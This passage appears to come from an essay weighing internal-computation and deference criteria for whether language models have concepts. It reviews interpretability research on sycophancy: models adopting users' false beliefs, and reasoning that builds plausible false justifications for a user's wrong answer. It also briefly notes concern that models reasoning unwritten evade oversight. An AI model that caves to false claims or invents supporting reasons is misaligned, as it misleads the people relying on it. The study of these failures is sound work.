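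Pandey then switched off the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B. The model's rate of agreement with users' false beliefs rose from 28 to 81 per cent, but its accuracy in judging statements on their own barely changed, going from 69 to 70 per cent. So the heads seem to help the model resist users' false beliefs, but it can judge statements without them. The same test in Qwen3-8B is less informative, because that model's accuracy was 50 per cent both before and after, no better than chance.

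The signal also remained after training against sycophancy. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B agreed with false beliefs 39 per cent of the time. Its successor, Llama-3.3-70B, has the same base weights but newer posttraining, and agreed only 3.5 per cent of the time. Yet the number of shared heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51. When Pandey removed the direction that distinguished wrong opinions from correct ones, agreement rose by 10.5 percentage points in the older model and by 27 in the newer one, so the newer model apparently relied more on its error signal.

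All this is good evidence that models use a signal of error when they resist a user, but weaker evidence that the signal is present when they give in. Pandey compared wrong opinions with correct ones, not opinions the model accepted with opinions it rejected, so a strong average signal could come mainly from the cases where the model resisted. Chen and colleagues make the related criticism that Pandey's method picks out heads that track truth rather than the heads that carry the user's opinion.

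Pandey's account and that of Wang and colleagues conflict less than they seem to. A person can notice that Sydney sounds wrong as the capital of Australia without "Canberra" coming to mind. Similarly, a model could contain a sign that the user is mistaken even if the right answer never gets ahead of the wrong one at any layer. In that case, "the old answer survives" would be too strong a description, because only a sign that the new answer is wrong would survive.

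An account of what happens between one layer and the next doesn't easily cover models that reason before answering. In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko (2026) studied four small reasoning models in conversations where a user suggested a wrong answer to a science question. For each sentence of a model's reasoning, he generated 20 continuations from just before it and 20 from just after, and compared how many reached the right answer. He called a sentence a sycophantic anchor if it lowered the success rate by at least 50 percentage points.

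In one conversation, the question was about events at tectonic plate boundaries, and the user had mentioned that a tsunami destroyed her grandmother's village. The model at first favoured the right answer, earthquakes and volcanoes. In its fifth sentence it mentioned the village and leaned towards the user's answer, tidal waves and sedimentation. The log ratio of the right answer's probability to that of the user's answer fell from 5.4 to −2.4, where zero means the two are equally likely.

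Duszenko concludes that the agreement built up during the reasoning rather than being fixed already by the prompt. In one model, about 41 per cent of the anchors contained a plausible but false reason for the user's answer. A model that reaches the user's view through such reasoning is doing more than replacing a finished answer. But it isn't updating well, because the village is no evidence about tectonic plates.

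### Giving way as a response to evidence

Under the updating hypothesis, sycophancy is an error in how much weight a model gives to a user's claim. Bayes' rule shows what the right weight would be in a simple case. Suppose that a question has four options, that a source is right 70 per cent of the time, and that its mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options. If B is correct, the source endorses B with probability 0.7. If A is correct, it endorses B with probability 0.1. Its endorsement should therefore multiply the odds of B against A by

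0.7 / 0.1 = 7.

After the correction, a model that had assigned A three times the probability of B should switch to B, but one that had assigned A ten times the probability of B should keep its answer. Both would be updating correctly.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found that models' answers move in the direction this rule implies, though they don't claim that models follow it exactly. They tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, and two Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, on questions that each model had first answered correctly. The models adopted a source's wrong answer more often when the source's stated record of accuracy was higher. When the user and a more credible source endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's.

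The researchers also tested whether models agree with users to please them. They told a model either that the user would see its answer or that only a private grader would, and in both cases they said that only correctness counted. The user's false claim had about the same effect either way, which is hard to explain if the model agrees to win the user's approval.

Models that resisted users also tended to resist better sources. For half the questions in this comparison, the model had previously answered wrongly and the suggested answer was right. Sonnet 5 adopted the suggested answer 78 per cent of the time when it came from the user and 98 per cent when it came from a source described in the prompt as trustworthy, compared with 21 and 27 per cent for Opus 5. By the usual measure, Opus 5 is much less sycophantic than Sonnet 5, but it is also much harder to correct.

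To find out whether the two tendencies share a mechanism, Shapira and colleagues looked for individual weights that support sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They collected 512 sycophantic answers from each model and estimated how much less likely the answers would become if a given weight *w* were zero. If ℓ is the model's loss on these answers, setting *w* to zero changes it by approximately

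−w · ∂ℓ/∂w.

The researchers excluded weights that mattered for ordinary answers, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring remaining weights to zero, about one weight in ten million. The models became less sycophantic, even on new questions and under new kinds of pressure, and their general abilities hardly changed. But the models also became less responsive to experts, reference works and tool results, including when those sources would have corrected a mistake. The researchers hadn't used any such sources to choose the weights.

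A second search, using claims from reliable sources in place of users' opinions, found about a third of the same 1,000 weights. Repeating the original search on new examples found 70 to 85 per cent of them, so the overlap between the two kinds of search is substantial but far from complete.

This seems to conflict with Kumar and Chopra's finding that removing the user direction hardly affected agreement with sources. The experiments used different models and different interventions, and zeroing weights throughout a network may disrupt more than removing one direction at one layer. Both results could also be explained if the mechanism by which models accept claims is partly shared and partly dependent on who makes the claim. Kumar and Chopra support this explanation with another experiment, in which they added a direction fitted to endorsements by sources during dialogues where a user kept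 insisting on something false. GPT-OSS then accepted the false claim 91 per cent of the time, up from 39 per cent.

It also matters for attempts to remove sycophancy. Removing the direction fitted to sources' endorsements reduced Qwen3.5's agreement with wrong sources from 42.7 to 5.2 per cent, but Kumar and Chopra didn't test whether the model could still learn from correct ones. Chen and colleagues likewise checked that a model without its opinion heads still knew the answers to ordinary questions, but not that it would accept a good correction. Shapira and colleagues' results suggest that it might not accept one.

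*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) offers a mathematical version of the updating hypothesis. It treats examples in a prompt as evidence for or against a hidden concept, and direct changes to a model's activations as changes to its prior belief. It correctly predicted that the two effects would add together and that behaviour could change suddenly once their sum was large enough. But the experiments were about the personas that models adopt, not corrections.

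Some findings are harder to describe as updating, because a model that ignores a speaker's expertise isn't weighing the speaker's claim properly. Wang and colleagues found that their seven models agreed with self-described professors about as often as with self-described beginners, and that the models' internal representations of the two groups largely overlapped. The models were small and the users were describing themselves, so this doesn't contradict the evidence that many models give more weight to experts cited in the prompt.

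In *No Matter Who You Are*, Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026) found that merely having someone to talk to makes models more sycophantic. They located features that distinguish replying to a person from continuing a text. Strengthening one of these features in the chat version of Gemma-2-9B made it reverse 85 per cent of its correct answers when challenged, up from 75 per cent. In base models, strengthening or weakening such features had no consistent effect. A model they trained to converse only with "John" was about as sycophantic towards people whose names it hadn't seen in training.

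The presence of a listener isn't evidence about the answer. In the private-grader experiment, a user still put a claim to the model, though she wouldn't see the reply, so the experiment needn't conflict with this. Posttraining may teach models to accommodate whoever is speaking to them, and this habit could increase the weight they give to the speaker's claims.

### When a prompt gives old words new roles

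The corrections discussed so far concern answers, whereas the reshaping hypothesis is about words. The best evidence for it comes from experiments that involve no correction. Park, Lee and colleagues (*ICLR* 2025) placed sixteen unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. They generated a long list of words by moving repeatedly between neighbouring squares, and gave only the list to Llama-3.1-8B. To continue the list, the model had to name a neighbour of the last word.

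As the list grew, the model's representations of the words rearranged themselves into the shape of the grid. The researchers measured this by adding up the squared distances between neighbours,

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²,

where *hᵢ* is the average representation of word *i*, and *Aᵢⱼ* is 1 if the two words are neighbours and 0 if not. *E* reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly. In a similar experiment with words in a ring, "apple" and "orange" were still close together in layer 6, as one would expect of two fruits. By layer 26 they were on opposite sides, where the ring put them.

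The model did not always replace old meanings so completely. It already represents the days of the week as a circle, in their usual order. When Park and colleagues put the days in a different order, the usual circle remained the most prominent pattern, and the new order appeared in weaker dimensions. With enough examples, the model still followed the new order.

Park and colleagues connect these results with conceptual-role theories, in which a word's role in thought determines its meaning. But the model may not be using the new arrangement at all. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* argues that the circuit that completes "Michael" with "Jordan" could do the whole task. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the list, the circuit predicts "bird" the next time "apple" appears, which is always a legal step. Disabling the attention heads that make up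 such circuits substantially reduced performance.

Copying can't be the full explanation in every case. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026), each square of a hidden grid could produce any of four words, and the researchers held back some of the possible pairs. The model still favoured words from neighbouring squares, even for the pairs held back. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) mixed steps from a ring and a grid in one prompt and found that the model's predictions depended on the structure of each in a way that simply counting past steps would not produce.

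Even so, a model may be unable to apply what it has learned about the words to anything else. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, repeated the grid experiment with four open models and confirmed that the representations changed. The models continued a list well when it began their own reply. They often failed when the list was in the user's message, with a few formatting tokens between it and the answer, although they had represented the grid just as well.

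The researchers also gave the models examples of a rule such as "go two squares down" and asked them to apply it to another word. On the smaller grid, the models got at most about 40 per cent right. When the prompt stated every word's position, some got more than 75 per cent, so the rule wasn't the main difficulty. In the examples of the rule, the words' representations reflected the grid less faithfully than they had in the list. Lepori and colleagues call such representations "inert". GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning models from 2025, did better when the words were in a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids.

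Explicit redefinitions have a stronger effect, but they don't seem to fix a word's meaning for the rest of the conversation either. Goworek and Dubossarsky, who told a model to read "letter" as "mouse", also tested odd sentences such as "The letter eats crumbs". Such a sentence had almost no effect on the model's next word choice without the instruction, and it left the new meaning in place when it followed the instruction. An ordinary sentence about a letter weakened the preference for the new use without restoring the old one. The model's predictions seemed to depend on both the instruction and later uses of the words, which looks more like updating on what "letter" means than a lasting change to the word. The researchers measured only these predictions, so they couldn't check what had happened to the model's representation.

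### What would count as deference about a concept

The studies of sycophancy, like the experiments with experts and friends, test whether a model changes an answer. They don't test whether it defers to a correction about a concept, like the one in Burge's example, where the doctor corrected how her patient used a word.

A correction about the word "insect" might not use the same mechanism as a correction about a fact. Pandey found that when models agree with opinions on contested matters that have no factual answer, they use many of the same attention heads but a nearly perpendicular direction. Correcting a model's use of a word could resemble correcting a fact, offering an opinion, or neither.

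Researchers could look for deference about a concept by copying the model's internal state at the word "insect", after the biologist's explanation, into a new conversation about scorpions. If the model then denied that scorpions are insects, the state would carry the explanation and not just a new answer about spiders. A user who insisted that all small crawling animals are insects should have much less effect, even if she were more emphatic. Removing the source direction would show whether the model accepted the explanation because of the biologist's standing or because of what she said. Either reason would be compatible with deference, since a competent speaker needn't have credentials.

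Finding the old classification still inside the model wouldn't rule out deference. Someone who has learned that a tomato is a fruit may still think of vegetables first, but she uses "fruit" properly if she reliably corrects herself. If the model overrode the old classification when saying that spiders aren't insects, but still included them when asked to list insects, it would merely be agreeing. It would be much closer to deferring if it overrode the old classification wherever it used the word "insect".

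A changed representation isn't enough either. The word lists in Park and colleagues' experiment didn't come from a speaker, and putting "apple" next to "sand" doesn't change which things are apples. Butlin's chatbot has to stop representing pen marks as tattoos, and its new classification has to guide what it asks and recommends. If that classification were as inert as the grids in Lepori and colleagues' models, the chatbot would have taken in the correction without being able to act on it.

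## Whether interpretability evidence can decide between the criteria

Suppose researchers run that experiment on the word "insect" and find that the internal state the biologist's explanation produced carries over to new questions, and that the model stops calling scorpions insects. Someone who judges by deference will conclude that the model has the concept of an insect, while someone who judges by internal computation may ask whether the model had a general representation of insects before the explanation. They could agree about every activation in the model and still disagree about whether it has the concept.

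Whether a model meets either criterion is largely an empirical question, and interpretability evidence can help answer it. Such evidence can show whether the model calculates a sum or recites a memorized answer, and whether a correction changes how the model classifies things or only what it says. But which criterion is correct depends on what having a concept consists in, which a model's activations can't show. Choosing between the criteria therefore requires a further premise about what a good criterion has to do. It might have to predict how a thinker will use a word in new cases, agree with clear human cases, or leave room for mistakes.

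### Predicting new uses

If the right criterion is the one that best predicts and explains new uses, internal computation seems to have the advantage. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that researchers who explain a network mainly want to know how it generalises to data it hasn't seen. They distinguish an explanation that only gives the same outputs as the network from one whose steps also match the network's own. An explanation of the first kind could match the network's answers to every question tried so far and get the next one wrong. If we know that the stubborn adder has a general procedure, we can predict its answer to a new sum, whereas knowing that the pliable reciter accepts correction doesn't tell us what it will say about a new pair of numbers.

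A defender of deference can ask which uses we want to predict. Burge's patient will stop saying that he has arthritis in his thigh once his doctor corrects him, and his readiness to accept correction predicts this better than his present beliefs do. It also explains how people with very different conceptions of a disease come to agree about who has it. This readiness must have some internal mechanism, which researchers can study. So the premise gives us a reason to look inside models, but not necessarily to prefer the internal-computation criterion.

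Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) make a point in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that supports this reply. They doubt that a network has one true division into parts, and think that the best level of description depends on what researchers want to explain or control. The best criterion for having a concept may also depend on what people want to know. An accountant wants to know whether a model will get tomorrow's sums right, while a hospital may care more about whether the model will follow its doctors when they revise the definition of a disease, so the two could choose different criteria.

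### Agreeing with human cases

Burge's patient is one of the clearest human cases philosophers have, and his case supports deference as the criterion. But human cases involving addition often support internal computation instead. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) imagine a student who does well on a tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other teachers' tests. The tutor starts to wonder whether the student cheated or memorised the answers to earlier questions. Learning that the student accepts every correction would do little to reassure the tutor.

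It is also unclear how far human cases apply to models, because abilities that go together in people can occur separately in a model. A patient who accepts that he can't have arthritis in his thigh will normally also see that he can't have it in his shin, remember this next week, and wonder what is really wrong with his leg. Since people usually have these abilities together, their cases don't show which ones matter for having the concept. According to the abstract of the talk *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any naturally intelligent system. The abstract suggests that these patterns highlight aspects of human thought that earlier research has mostly overlooked and that may be essential to what we mean by "concept". If that is right, our judgements about people may give no clear answer in just the cases where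 the two criteria disagree.

### Leaving room for mistakes

A thinker can have a concept and still misapply it, so a criterion that ruled this out would be wrong. The deference criterion easily allows for the patient's mistake, because his doctors set the standard he fails to meet. The internal view needs a standard that a model's own states can fail to meet.

This is difficult because we can't count a system's errors until we know what its answers mean, as an example from Cappelen and Dever shows. A programmer trains a system to predict which loans will default, then retrains it to avoid the defaults that cost the bank most. It now misses more of the ordinary defaults. The system has become less accurate if its "yes" still means that a loan is safe from default, but if "yes" now means safe from *costly* default, it may be making no more mistakes than before.

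Defenders of the internal view can answer, following Coelho Mollo and Millière, that training gives internal states their functions, so the retraining itself changed the standard for the loan system. They can also distinguish what a model can do from how it performs on a particular occasion. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that a model may miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry" because it receives the word in chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry", not because it cannot count.

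This explains slips, but the patient's belief about his thigh isn't a slip, because he would say the same thing even when thinking as carefully as he can. Deference has trouble with the opposite kind of case. The stubborn adder calls products "sums", which looks like a mistake. But if refusing correction means that its word "sum" doesn't have the ordinary meaning, then it isn't wrong about sums. A thinker could then avoid being mistaken about a concept just by being stubborn enough, which can't be right.

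### Dividing the work

Perhaps the criteria answer different questions, and internal computation determines whether a system has a concept at all, while deference determines which concept it has. Butlin's test suggests this compromise, since it requires representations before deference becomes relevant.

The compromise works well for Block's machine. Nothing inside the machine could be a concept of arthritis, so accepting correction doesn't give it one. The compromise also works for Burge's two communities. The patient is internally the same in both, so he has a concept in both, but it is a concept of arthritis in only one because he defers to different doctors in each.

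The deference criterion works badly for the stubborn adder, which has a general procedure for addition but defers to nobody. If only deference can settle which concept the adder has, the question has no answer. Yet its concept is surely closer to addition than to anything else, because of its procedure. Experts raise the same problem, since a rheumatologist doesn't have the concept of arthritis by deferring to someone else.

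Luke had no concept of Peano until he learned the name from a one-sentence article. His case raises a different difficulty for the compromise, which treats him as having a concept first and then getting its content from other people.

The compromise also assumes that a word corresponds to one internal state. Claude uses one set of pathways to add and seems to have learned separately how to explain addition. A teacher's correction might change its explanation without changing the pathways it uses to add. It would then be unclear whether Claude had deferred about addition or only about how to describe it.

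On a more modest version, deference helps to settle which concept a thinker has when her own abilities leave this open, and her history and surroundings may help too. This seems more plausible because it explains why deference matters so much for "elm", given that Putnam couldn't tell elms from beeches, and so little for "sum". But it no longer gives us a rule for deciding cases, because we have to judge how much a thinker's own abilities leave open, and the two sides will often disagree about that.

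### Four imagined networks

An imagined experiment shows what we could learn from looking inside a model and what would remain in dispute. Researchers train four small networks to answer questions such as 68 + 57. Two learn addition. The other two learn quus, which is the same as addition except that it gives 5 whenever either number is 57 or more. The researchers also plant one wrong answer in the addition networks' training data, so that they answer 115 to 68 + 57. All four networks get this question wrong, and the same correction applies to all of them.

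A question can come with a note from an expert or a passer-by that gives the answer to a different question. In earlier training with different symbols, one network in each pair learned to make its answers consistent with an expert's notes, while the other learned to ignore all notes.

An expert, who uses "+" for addition like everyone else in her community, now tells each network that 68 + 57 is 125. The researchers ask that question again, and then ask about 70 + 60, which her note didn't mention. Suppose they get these answers:

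| Network | 68 + 57 before | 68 + 57 after | 70 + 60 before | 70 + 60 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plus, receptive | 115 | 125 | 130 | 130 |
| Plus, resistant | 115 | 115 | 130 | 130 |
| Quus, receptive | 5 | 125 | 5 | 130 |
| Quus, resistant | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The researchers inspect the circuits before and after the correction. All four networks add with dials like those Nanda and colleagues found. The plus networks also have a small component that recognises the pair 68 and 57 and forces the answer 115. The quus networks have a gate that detects any number of 57 or more and forces the answer 5. In the receptive networks, the expert's note switches off the component or the gate, but a passer-by's note doesn't. In the resistant networks, neither note has any effect. The weights stay the same, so the old answers return when the note is gone.

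Inspecting the receptive quus network lets the researchers predict its answers to questions they haven't asked, because they can see that the whole gate is off. From its answers alone, they couldn't rule out that it had changed its answers for only some large numbers.

The next table shows whether each network had the concept of addition before the correction. It leaves out the generality constraint, which networks this small would fail because they can't combine numbers with anything else. The last column shows the results under the original compromise.

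| Network | Internal computation | Deference | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plus, receptive | Has it | Has it | Has it |
| Plus, resistant | Has it | Lacks it | Has a concept, but nothing settles which |
| Quus, receptive | Lacks it, has quus instead | Has it, but is wrong about large numbers | Has it, but is wrong about large numbers |
| Quus, resistant | Lacks it, has quus instead | Lacks it | Has a concept, but nothing settles which |

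Someone who also requires an intention to use "+" as other people do would probably say that all four networks lack the concept.

The receptive quus network is the hardest case. Its dials could add all along, but they didn't control its answers to larger sums without the expert's note. Queloz and Beckmann require the sound circuitry to control the output, so by their standard the network seems to gain the concept of addition when the note arrives and lose it when the note is gone. A defender of the internal view might object that the network always had the concept and the gate suppressed it, but that would mean dropping the control requirement. By the deference criterion, the network had the concept the whole time and briefly stopped making a mistake. Both criteria's descriptions fit what the researchers saw the gate do.

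Interpretability evidence also couldn't prove that 115 was a mistake. A sceptic could say that the plus networks were correctly following an operation that differs from addition only at 68 + 57. On the internal view, the answer is a mistake because it comes from a patch on a general procedure. On the deference view, it is a mistake because the network is disposed to follow experts who would reject it, but that reason doesn't apply to the resistant network.

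Now suppose that the experts had used "+" for quus. Before any correction, the four networks would be no different inside. But by the deference criterion, both receptive networks would have the concept of quus, and only the quus one would be right about large numbers. So nobody could tell from a network's circuit which community it belonged to.

Cappelen and Dever argue that what an AI system's outputs mean "cannot be found by looking at the internal computational structure". They look instead to outside factors, such as the system's causal history. A language model may contain a great deal of information about how doctors use "arthritis", but how doctors actually use the word is a fact about the doctors. Internal structure can still help explain a system's decisions, although Cappelen and Dever are tempted to conclude that it is irrelevant, since people have always explained their own decisions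 without knowing how their brains work. Someone who exchanged messages with both Block's machine and the real Aunt Bertha would have to look inside to find out which was which.

### Fragile probes and shallow tests

It can be hard to establish even whether a real model meets a criterion. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that internal methods are too fragile to show by themselves whether a model has beliefs, desires or intentions. They mention an early probe for truth, trained on affirmative statements, that failed on negated ones. Later probes have done better. But a probe that separates true statements from false ones might be detecting expert consensus rather than truth, because the two so often coincide.

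Friedman and Duede worry mainly that probes can't tell belief from acceptance. During a trial, a lawyer may accept that her client is innocent without believing it. Both states affect what she says, so a probe might find the same signal for each. Philosophers tell them apart by changing the circumstances. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, whereas acceptance varies with what is at stake. A model that adopts the biologist's use of "insect" might likewise accept it only temporarily. To find out, researchers would have to vary the stakes, the wording of the questions, the tools the model can use and the earlier conversation.

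Friedman and Duede think that studies of behaviour should guide the use of internal methods. They borrow an example from neuroscience about fish that find objects in the dark with a weak electric field. Scientists had been studying the fish with signals that covered the whole body. When they watched the fish hunt, they realised that such signals mostly came from other fish trying to communicate, and that prey produced much narrower ones. Tests with narrow signals then revealed a filtering mechanism that the scientists would otherwise have missed. Similarly, researchers who studied a language model's handling of "arthritis" only in exam questions might miss a mechanism that matters when a confused patient misuses the word.

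The usual reply is that behaviour doesn't determine mechanism, since many algorithms can give the same answers. Williams and colleagues accept this, but they think it is misleading to contrast studying mechanisms with studying behaviour. We know what an internal part does only from its effects on the whole system's behaviour.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested what happens when we judge models by behavioural standards designed for people. Exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to expose the mistake. The researchers call such a set of questions a *keystone*. Let *f*\* be the correct way of sorting examples of a concept, and *F* the set of ways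 in which people might sort them. A set of questions *S* is a keystone if it is a smallest set for which

if *f* is in *F*, and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*.

A model might sort examples in a way that isn't in *F*. It could then answer every question in *S* correctly and still misunderstand the concept.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, all now well out of date, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. But after a correct definition, they failed 40 per cent of the time at producing an example, and just as often at editing one. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't rhyme. For sorting examples, the researchers report a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale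 where guessing scores 1, so about 27 or 28 per cent of the answers were wrong.

A critical post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that this scale makes the results look worse, and that people can't always apply what they can define either. Both points are fair. If many people who can define a haiku can't recognise one, the definition is not a keystone.

The idea of a keystone also helps in thinking about deference. If a person agrees that spiders aren't insects because they have eight legs, we can be fairly confident that she will also stop calling scorpions insects. We can infer much less when a model accepts a correction, because it might not apply the correction to anything else.

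Mancoridis and colleagues found these failures by giving the models more tasks, without looking inside them, which fits Friedman and Duede's view. But more tasks may not be enough. When the researchers required correct answers about several examples as well as a correct definition, the models that passed did only modestly better on further examples. Block's machine would also pass any test its programmers had thought of.

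### How much of a model researchers can read

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks completely. The team now prioritises work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). One reason is that researchers need to investigate misbehaviour in current models. Another is the concern that newer models do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes problems harder to catch by reading what they write. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

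One newer method translates a model's activations into ordinary English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions. If a description said that a model was treating spiders as insects, researchers would still have to check this some other way, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did with their own case studies.

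Other researchers are hopeful about understanding networks much more fully. Cammarata's working hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* is that single neurons, the network's basic units, are much easier to understand than most people in the field have thought. Preliminary checks of the model Qwen3-32B counted each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, and roughly 90 per cent seemed to have one main job, while only 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that models usually spread a fact over many neurons, but these neurons generally represent things related to the fact, so researchers can still read it.

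Shone and Dunlap also describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that makes the word "John" more likely, both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. They can say exactly what the neuron contributes, and it is the same in both cases. To find out which John the model is writing about, they have to look at the rest of its internal state and at how people outside the model use the name.
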